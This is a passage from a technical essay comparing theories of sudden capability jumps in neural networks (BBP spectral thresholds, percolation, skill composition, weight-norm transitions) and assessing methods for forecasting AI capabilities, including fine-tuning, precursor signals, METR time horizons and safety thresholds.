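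Nobody appears to have fitted either theory to capability scores from many seeds. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) does something similar for grokking. It measures critical exponents, which describe how a system behaves near a transition, and estimates one of them from the variation between independent runs. Its direct estimates of five exponents were within 10% of its theoretical values, but its theory isn't BBP and it doesn't study capability jumps across model sizes.

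The seed experiments make it hard to defend a single critical size for every skill. In the addition task of Zhao and colleagues, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, which looks like a fixed minimum. But the networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high. Averaging over many seeds would give a smoother curve, but it would show the chance of success rather than the course of any one run. In the Pythia models, the copying skill still appeared between one checkpoint and the next.

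## Do other mechanisms explain the jumps better, and how could one tell?

A curve can also stay flat and then rise steeply when scattered facts become connected, when a task needs several skills at once, or when a network stops relying on a shortcut late in training. Some of these mechanisms fit particular jumps better than BBP does, but the shape of a curve is rarely enough to tell them apart.

### Facts that join up

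Percolation theory describes how a set of points becomes connected as links are added at random. With few links, the points form many small clusters. Past a critical number of links, one cluster contains a sizeable share of the points.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a small transformer trained on an artificial language. The language has a grammar and rules about which words belong together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. Its 900 entities and 18,000 properties fall into 10 separate classes. Every property in a class suits every entity in it, but the training text contains only some of these pairs.

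The model trained on fresh text at every step and learned in three stages. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs can connect which subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words. The losses on these tasks also dropped, so strict marking didn't cause the sharp improvements. In the third stage, it learned which descriptions suit which entities. Its accuracy reached 30–35%, while memorising pairs would have given 20% at most, so it must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

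The percolation model covers only the third stage. Each entity and property is a point, and each entity-property pair that has appeared in the text is a link. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, a learner can infer that lawyers have the other properties of men. With E entities and K properties, a large cluster forms once the learner has seen about √(EK) different pairs, or a fraction 1/√(EK) of all possible pairs. For one class in this language, that is about 400 pairs out of 162,000.

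Quadrupling the number of properties, K, should therefore double the training needed. When Lubana and colleagues varied K, the accuracy curves for descriptions lined up after they divided the training steps by √K, as predicted. But the point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled as K^1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold. They leave this unexplained. The curves are averages over three seeds.

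The square-root scaling doesn't favour percolation over BBP, because both predict it. Suppose we write one class as a table with E rows and K columns, with a 1 wherever the text has paired the row's word with the column's word. When a fraction p of the pairs has appeared, the class adds a signal of strength p√(EK) to the table. The randomness in which pairs have appeared hides any signal weaker than √p × (EK)^(1/4). The signal reaches this limit at p = 1/√(EK), which is also the percolation threshold. The noise formula assumes a table with more 1s than this one, so the scaling is more trustworthy than the exact value.

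False pairs, such as sentences in which telephones walk, could help distinguish the two explanations. A few such sentences would soon link all the classes into one cluster, and a chain of links would no longer show which words belong together. A spectral method could still find the classes, although it would need somewhat more data. The experiment can't decide between the two explanations because its language never mixed the classes.

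Like BBP, percolation has a threshold that depends on the data, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3 improved with size alone.

### Tasks that need several skills

If a task needs several skills at once, gradual progress on each can multiply into a steep rise in performance on the task. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) showed this with image-generating diffusion models trained on pictures that varied in shape, colour and size. The training set covered four of the eight combinations and contained no small blue triangles.

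The models learned to control size and shape early and colour late. Around the 40th pass through the data, they suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. The score for this was the product of the scores for shape, colour and size, so it stayed low until the colour score rose. An average of the same three scores rose smoothly. Composition therefore explains why the combined score depended on colour, but not why colour improved when it did. In a related experiment, control of shape appeared only after the training set included a critical number of large red triangles, so a component skill can have a threshold too.

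Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a model has a fixed chance p of acquiring each skill at each training step, its chance of having all m skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^m.

For small p, the chance of having a single skill rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in training. The same rise takes a 2.9-fold increase for having all 10 skills in a set of 10, and a 1.8-fold increase for all 100 in a set of 100. Combining more skills makes the rise much steeper without delaying it very long, because the training needed grows only as log m. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) reaches a compatible conclusion, deriving from scaling laws that models become competent at combinations of skills at nearly the same scale as at the individual skills.

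Tests on language models support the order of events but don't always fit the multiplication formula. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, combined tasks emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In the other 22, the models reached the accuracy threshold on a combined task while still below it on at least one component, which the simple formula doesn't allow. The order was stable across models when the accuracy threshold was fixed, but not when it was a fraction of each model's best score.

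*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) finds a larger failure in the opposite direction. It studies skills stored as soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned input placed before the question while the language model itself stays unchanged. One skill, for example, shifts a row of digits to the left, and another swaps neighbouring digits. Most of the skills worked almost perfectly alone, so multiplying their accuracies would predict near-perfect results for a pair. But when the model had to apply two skills in a single call, its average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it used two calls, with the second starting from the written output of the first, its average accuracy was 88–100%.

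The researchers then retrained each skill alongside fixed versions of others. Median accuracy for these pairs rose to 98% in one model and 95% in another. When they replaced the partner with a separately trained version of the same skill, median accuracy fell to 13% and below 1%, respectively, even though each replacement worked at least 90% of the time on its own.

Training soft prompts on a frozen model is very different from ordinary training, in which skills develop together. Still, the result suggests that combining two skills can require learning beyond the skills themselves. A jump on a multi-step task could then occur when the model learns to connect the steps, even if it learned each step much earlier.

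### Leaving a shortcut late

In the standard grokking experiment, a network learns addition on a clock face with p hours, where a sum that reaches p starts again from zero. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums, soon memorises them, and only much later gets the others right.

The delay can be very regular. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* reports on 30 networks with p = 97, each trained from different starting weights on a different half of the sums. All 30 reached 99% accuracy on the unseen sums between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The copying skill in the Pythia models, by contrast, appeared at widely different times.

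Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, explain such delays by the size of the weights. They assume that a network can fit its training data in two ways, with a shortcut that needs large weights or with a better solution that needs smaller ones. The network finds the shortcut first. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then pulls it slowly towards the better solution. The delay is proportional to

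(1/(ηλ)) × log(V₁/V₂),

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and V₁ and V₂ are the squared sizes of the weights in the two solutions. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

They tested the account on small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured border that usually indicated the class. When the border indicated the correct class 50% of the time, the network classified 78% of borderless photographs correctly. When the border was always correct, the figure was 10%, the same as guessing. A stronger shortcut is therefore harder to unlearn, but many theories would predict that. The account's more specific prediction, that the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, failed on these photographs.

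The theory also predicts that moderate weight decay should help a network leave the shortcut. In the main experiment, however, networks with weak decay scored 58–69% on borderless photographs, compared with 55–58% for those with moderate decay. A larger network did best with moderate decay. The paper is inconsistent about which solution has the larger weights. The proof requires that the shortcut has them, but in the passage on language models the better solution does, in which case weight decay would keep the network in the shortcut.

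For language models, Truong and Truong offer only a hypothesis. If the two solutions become more similar in size as models grow, the switch between them will happen within the training budget above some critical model size. Stronger weight decay should lower that critical size, and the total size of the weights should peak and fall before the score jumps. They have tested neither prediction. The theory assumes that the network already fits its training data perfectly, which is unlikely for a language model that sees most of its text once. The theory may be more relevant to models that learn a wrong rule from a small training set, like the question-forming models of Zhao and colleagues.

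### What each mechanism predicts

The table compares these mechanisms with BBP and with online learning, where k is the information exponent.

| Mechanism | What sets the threshold | Does the rise sharpen in larger systems? | Differences between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 1/s² samples per dimension | Yes, as n^(−1/3) | Large only near the threshold |
| Online learning, k of 3 or more | About d^(k−1) samples | In each run, but not in the average | Very different learning times |
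| Percolation | About √(EK) pairs | Yes | Large only near the threshold |
| Composition | The slowest skill and the number of skills | Only if the task needs more skills | Depend on the component skills |
| Norm hierarchy | Weight decay and the ratio of weight sizes | No prediction | No prediction |

BBP and percolation are hard to tell apart by the shape or width of the transition. Both are continuous, and in a simple random graph the largest cluster grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, as R² does in BBP. The critical window also shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the system's size in both cases. Measuring the width can rule out a change that is merely steep, but identifying the mechanism requires other evidence.

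### How a finite-size test works

Physicists distinguish a true transition from a steep but smooth change by repeating the measurement on systems of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. Matsumura and Haga (2025), in *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, applied it to echo state networks, which have fixed random connections and train only their output weights. The task is to detect whether the current digit in a stream of ones and zeros differs from an earlier one, which no purely linear network can do. Stronger inputs make the nodes respond less linearly, and at some input strength the score rises rapidly from zero.

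The test has three steps:

1. For each number of nodes N, fit a curve to the score and find where it is steepest.
2. Plot the steepest slope and its location against N. The slope grew as N^α, and the location moved towards zero as N^(−β).
3. Compare the exponents. A curve that is squeezed towards zero gets steeper even if its shape stays the same, so the rise is really sharpening only if α is larger than β.

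Matsumura and Haga found that α was larger and inferred that the score would jump in an infinitely large network. The slope of R² at the threshold also helps to tell a jump from a BBP transition. As the system grows, this slope increases without limit for a jump but approaches a finite value for a BBP transition. The test works only with R², since R itself has an infinite slope at a BBP threshold.

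They also found that a thousandfold increase in the noise inside the network raised the critical input strength only tenfold, so the threshold followed the cube root of the noise. They conclude that the transition can't simply reflect a better signal-to-noise ratio, because the threshold would then be proportional to the noise. However, signal and noise can also explain the cube root. The nodes' response to a weak input x is close to x − x³/3, and the task can use only the nonlinear part. That part grows as x³, so it overtakes the noise when x passes the cube root of the noise. A test of where the threshold lies therefore has to measure the part of the signal that the task uses.

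Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran a similar test on a small transformer. They used p as the system size and varied the fraction of sums in the training set, with 50 seeds for each combination. They measured how much of the variation in the network's internal activity lay in its five leading directions, rather than measuring accuracy.

The Binder cumulant, calculated from the spread across seeds, is a number whose curves for different system sizes should cross at the same point if there is a true transition. The curves crossed when the training set held roughly 40% of the sums. The peak variation between seeds also kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth change it would level off. The type of transition remains unclear, because one diagnostic suggested a jump but the seeds near the threshold formed a single group, and a jump should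 produce two.

The location of this threshold is a problem for the simplest BBP account. The number of training sums grows as p², but the number of possible inputs grows only as p. If the spike strength stayed constant, the critical fraction should fall as 1/p, a drop of more than 60% between p = 149 and p = 397. Bi and colleagues found no significant drift in the fraction. BBP could still fit their result if the spike strength fell as 1/√p, but somebody would have to measure that separately.

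A known BBP transition passes the finite-size test. In Park and colleagues' linear network, the overlap approached the predicted curve as the number of outputs rose from 128 to 1,024, and the Binder curves crossed at the predicted step size.

### Which tests have reached language models?

**Jump or continuous rise.** Nobody appears to have measured the overlap R for a skill in a language model, partly because nobody knows the true direction for a skill such as addition. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two training runs. If the leading direction in each run has overlap R with the true direction and is otherwise random, the two leading directions have an overlap of about R² with each other. This works for a network's first layer when both runs use the same photographs. A language model's layers take internal representations as input, and the axes of these differ between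 runs, so researchers would have to align the models first. The behavioural evidence is mixed. Exam scores in Du and colleagues' study rose gradually after a flat stretch, but the Pythia models' copying skill appeared between checkpoints as they learned attention patterns. Even a clear jump would rule out only the ordinary BBP transition, because some related signal-recovery problems have discontinuous transitions.

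**Width.** Nobody seems to have done this test on language models either. The classic plots can't be used for it because they put model size on the horizontal axis, so model size can't also serve as the system size. An experimenter could put the amount of data on that axis instead and plot a curve for each of several model sizes. The ten-seed Pythia models already have this structure. But Bi and colleagues warn that changing a network's width or depth changes the kind of system as well as its size, which is why they varied the task instead.

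Testing where the jump occurs could single out BBP most clearly. If a skill's examples become half as common in the training text, BBP predicts that the model will need four times as much text to reach the jump, while the quantization model predicts twice as much. Gu and colleagues came close to this test when they varied the share of invented biographies in the training text, but a full test would also need to measure spike strength independently of the score.

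**Seeds.** Baherwani and colleagues compared language models trained with different random seeds and saw skills appear at scattered times. This scatter counts against a plain BBP or percolation threshold and fits online learning with a high information exponent better. Composition could also produce it if each component arrives at random, so comparing seeds can't separate these last two explanations unless researchers also track the components.

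**Does an outlier appear before the score rises?** No published test on a language model has compared an outlier with both a predicted threshold and the score on a particular skill. In Xu's small networks that grokked, the leading singular values separated clearly only after accuracy had risen. In the 30 grokking runs described above, the variation between runs in the total size of the weights peaked at epoch 118, and accuracy on the unseen sums rose fastest at epoch 145. The peak in variation is an early sign of the change, but it isn't an eigenvalue leaving the bulk.

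BBP doesn't always predict that an outlier will be visible before a score rises. Just past the threshold, the leading eigenvector's overlap with the signal grows much faster than the gap between the outlier and the bulk, so a score with partial credit could start to rise before anybody noticed the outlier. A more informative test would check whether the leading eigenvectors already contain the skill, for instance by removing those directions from the model and measuring how much the score drops.

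## Could a threshold of this kind help forecast capabilities?

If capabilities followed the BBP model, a forecaster could calculate how much data a skill needs even when no model yet shows a trace of it. The threshold is d/s² samples, where d is the dimension of the data and s is the strength of the signal, but nobody knows either value for a skill such as addition. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the predicted threshold could be 27 times too high or too low.

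In this model, the spike strength s is hard to measure in advance. Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk whatever the value of s. Its position can be used to calculate s only after the threshold is crossed and the eigenvalue separates from the bulk, which is too late to forecast the transition.

A forecaster might get around this by making the skill more common in the training text. Because the threshold is proportional to 1/s², doubling the examples of the skill should cut the threshold to a quarter, if the noise stays the same. The forecaster could then measure the threshold on this modified text and multiply it by four to get the threshold for ordinary text.

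### A faint warning below the threshold

Below the threshold, the top eigenvector contains no information about the signal, but the spectrum as a whole does. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, calculate how well a test based on all the eigenvalues can distinguish a single weak spike from pure noise. They call the usual description of the threshold as an impossibility limit "overly pessimistic".

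One test for a spike uses the outlier formula, (1 + s)(1 + c/s), in the range where no outlier exists. The formula still gives a point above the bulk there, and the test sums the logarithms of the distances from that point to every eigenvalue. Eigenvalues slightly closer to the point than noise alone would put them are evidence of a spike.

Much of this evidence comes from the total variance, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. A spike of size s raises this sum by s on average, while chance typically moves it by about √(2c). With a spike of 0.5 and 2 samples per dimension, chance typically moves the sum by 1, twice what the spike adds. The total is useful only to an analyst who knows the noise level exactly, because slightly stronger noise would also raise it.

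The table shows the highest probability of detecting the same spike that any eigenvalue-based test can achieve with a 5% false alarm rate. The threshold for this spike is 4 samples per dimension. The values follow from the formulas of Onatski and colleagues.

| Samples per dimension | Chance of detection, noise level known | Chance of detection, noise level unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
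| 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 21% | 14% |
| 3.6 | 28% | 21% |
| 3.96 | 45% | 38% |

A test that uses only the largest eigenvalue would report a spike 5% of the time in every row, the same rate as for pure noise. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the eigenvalues are with and without a spike, comes close to the values in the table. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin reach a similar result for several hidden directions in *Signal Detection in High Dimension* (2012), where older tests fall far short of the best possible performance.

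These warnings are weak. At half the critical amount of data, an alarm is about three times as likely with a spike as without one. A forecaster who started with a 10% belief that a signal was there would move to about 24%. A larger system doesn't help, since the percentages are already the limits for large d and n. The alarm also doesn't identify the spike's direction, so even if it were correct, the forecaster wouldn't know what the signal was.

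Even a test that only detects whether some signal is present would be of little use in a language model. The test needs a precise description of the noise, and the measured spectra of language models look nothing like equal, independent noise plus one spike. A model in training is also learning thousands of patterns at once, so some signal is always present, whereas a useful early warning has to concern a particular skill.

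### Bringing the jump forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned weak models on particular skills, which means they trained existing models further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore earlier, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data makes this happen even earlier.

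Their forecast works backwards from this shift. They took saved checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and fine-tuned each one on different amounts of data. They then fitted a curve that is flat down to some critical loss E and climbs in a straight line below it, with

E = k (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the predicted critical loss for a model without fine-tuning. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

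On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true critical loss. To test how early they could have predicted it, Snell and colleagues removed the later checkpoints one by one. The method still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K (maths problems), 2.3 times less on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, so the 3.9 figure may be partly luck.

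An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that performance would begin to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by more than a factor of two. They could not test the prediction because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

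The method resembles the enrichment experiment, because fine-tuning data contain little except the skill. The assumed curve also has a kink, as a BBP transition does in R². But the formula for E is an empirical fit, and Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the critical point. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. If it brings out an existing ability, the shift is not evidence about a learning threshold, though the forecast could still be accurate.

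### Forecasting the score itself

Developers more often try to predict a task score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that used this approach. Only 18 (39%) followed the smooth relation that these forecasts depend on. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

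Only the last of these patterns looks like a threshold, so even a perfect theory of thresholds would correct only some of the failed forecasts. Whether scores followed a trend also depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used different models, a different question format and a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

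A more specific measure than the overall loss can forecast capabilities better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives a model a worked solution and records how well it predicts each step. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step fairly well when given the previous ones. The paper uses the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million training steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from the loss and 5.5 from compute.

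That is a much longer range than fine-tuning gave, but extending a trend is easier than finding where one begins. The result also comes from a single training run, and on one test, OpenBookQA, the forecast from compute was almost exact while the new method missed by 6.9 points. On harder reasoning problems, the researchers extrapolated only the measure, not the scores.

A measure that improves smoothly from the start may reflect something other than the skill, such as general fluency. This could mislead a forecaster, because the measure would keep improving even if the model never acquired the skill.

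### Signals inside the network

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) looked for warnings in models' internal activity. Billa trained small transformers of five sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and recorded how many dimensions their internal representations effectively used. On the harder tasks, this number usually changed before the score did. It differed between easy and hard tasks, but that distinction was already obvious from the tasks themselves. Using it to order pairs of tasks gave the correct order 78% of the time among hard tasks, but only 27% among easy ones and 26% where the order of two tasks reversed between model sizes. In the Pythia language models, the warnings for individual tasks were inconsistent. Billa describes the result as "not a prediction tool".

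Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, had more success by tracking a known mechanism. To continue a repeated passage, a model first needs an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds and raised an alarm when this head began to form. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm, and the alarms predicted the order in which the runs acquired it almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

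Howe also fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new set-ups. Its 300-step interval contained the time the skill appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule would have failed at other learning rates, because the delay between the alarm and the skill shrank or grew as training as a whole sped up or slowed down. In all 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the skill's appearance, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a multiple of the alarm time. The new rule was right in all five runs of another blind test. But its interval for a typical run is about 1,400 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest of the original 30 runs.

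Howe also trained some networks that could never learn the skill, because the data contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of these. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all 10 networks that couldn't learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in copying. A precursor is therefore a reliable warning only if the forecaster knows what else might produce it.

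All this concerns one skill in small models. Howe points out that researchers don't know the precursors of most worrying capabilities, and that a leading laboratory trains its largest model once, with no failed versions for comparison.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | How far ahead it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Task examples and saved checkpoints | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
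| Worked solutions (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*) | Expert solutions and a trend to extend | 18 times the training steps |
| Precursor (Howe) | A known mechanism | About 1.2 times the training steps |

How predictable a skill is also depends on how broadly we define it. In five series of Pythia models, Howe found that general copying appeared at the same saved checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tested individual copying prompts in the same model family and found that the models began to succeed on them at widely scattered times.

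### A regular trend with irregular parts

The most regular forecasts average over many tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

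METR fits a smooth curve to a model's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. But a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It usually had six attempts at each task, and a model with a 20% chance of success would fail all six about a quarter of the time.

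Many sudden gains on single tasks can add up to a regular trend, just as many small thresholds can add up to a smooth loss. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, a model either can or can't do each one, and it gains them at points spread evenly over ten doublings of the horizon. Each doubling then adds ten tasks, and each sudden gain raises the average score by one percentage point. The trend would look the same if every task improved gradually, so its regularity isn't evidence for either sudden or gradual gains.

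The averaging fails when many tasks depend on the same new ingredient. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several broad measures around when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. The evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and models are therefore easier to train. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the progress that followed.

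*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of this kind. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra instead forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was soon estimated at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November would fall well within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40, but it comes from different tasks, so it can't establish whether the forecast was too low.

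The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error of that size would shift the date when models reach any given horizon by about four months.

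Equal steps in the time horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved at a constant rate would appear to leap through the first range because the horizon measures ability in units of task length.

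### Setting safety thresholds

Some developers promise to add stronger safeguards once a model can perform a particular dangerous task. The METR trend can help them decide how quickly to prepare. If the danger begins at four times the present horizon, they have about seven months at the current rate, subject to the errors above. But they can't use the trend to predict when a model will learn one specific skill, such as a step in making a weapon, because a single task hardly affects the average.

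A chance-level score on such a skill is weak evidence that models with lower loss will also lack it. Du and colleagues conclude from their exam results that extrapolating from models above the critical loss can't predict every ability that will appear at lower loss. Limiting model size would not solve the problem, because, as they note, LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. LLaMA-13B's developers had used more text and filtered it better.

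The fine-tuning results suggest how often to test. On the least predictable task, the warning came at about half the necessary compute, so a developer would need to fine-tune and test at least once each time compute doubles. If each new model uses ten times the compute of the last, testing only finished models would leave gaps wider than even the longest warning, which spanned a 4.3-fold increase in compute. Testing checkpoints during training would close those gaps. The fine-tuned score also matters in itself, because anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it.

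### Which forecasts the BBP model supports

The BBP model is better at predicting how a threshold moves than where it is. Once researchers have located a skill's threshold in one training mixture, the inverse-square rule predicts it for another if the noise and the effective dimension stay the same. The model also predicts how the overlap grows past the threshold, but not how a task score depends on the overlap.

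A threshold of this kind can't predict when, or at what model size, a skill that no model has yet shown will appear. In the limiting theory, the overlap is zero at both 10% and 90% of the critical amount of data, so a flat curve doesn't show how far away the threshold is, or whether there is one. A new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, could change the signal, the noise and the learner together, and thresholds measured under the old method might no longer apply.

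The order in which skills appear may be easier to forecast than their timing, because it was similar across the models that Liu and colleagues tracked, even those from different families. Copying and simple pronoun questions, for example, came early in all of them. An evaluator could therefore treat the skills that usually come just before a dangerous one as a warning, even without knowing how much more training the dangerous skill would take.
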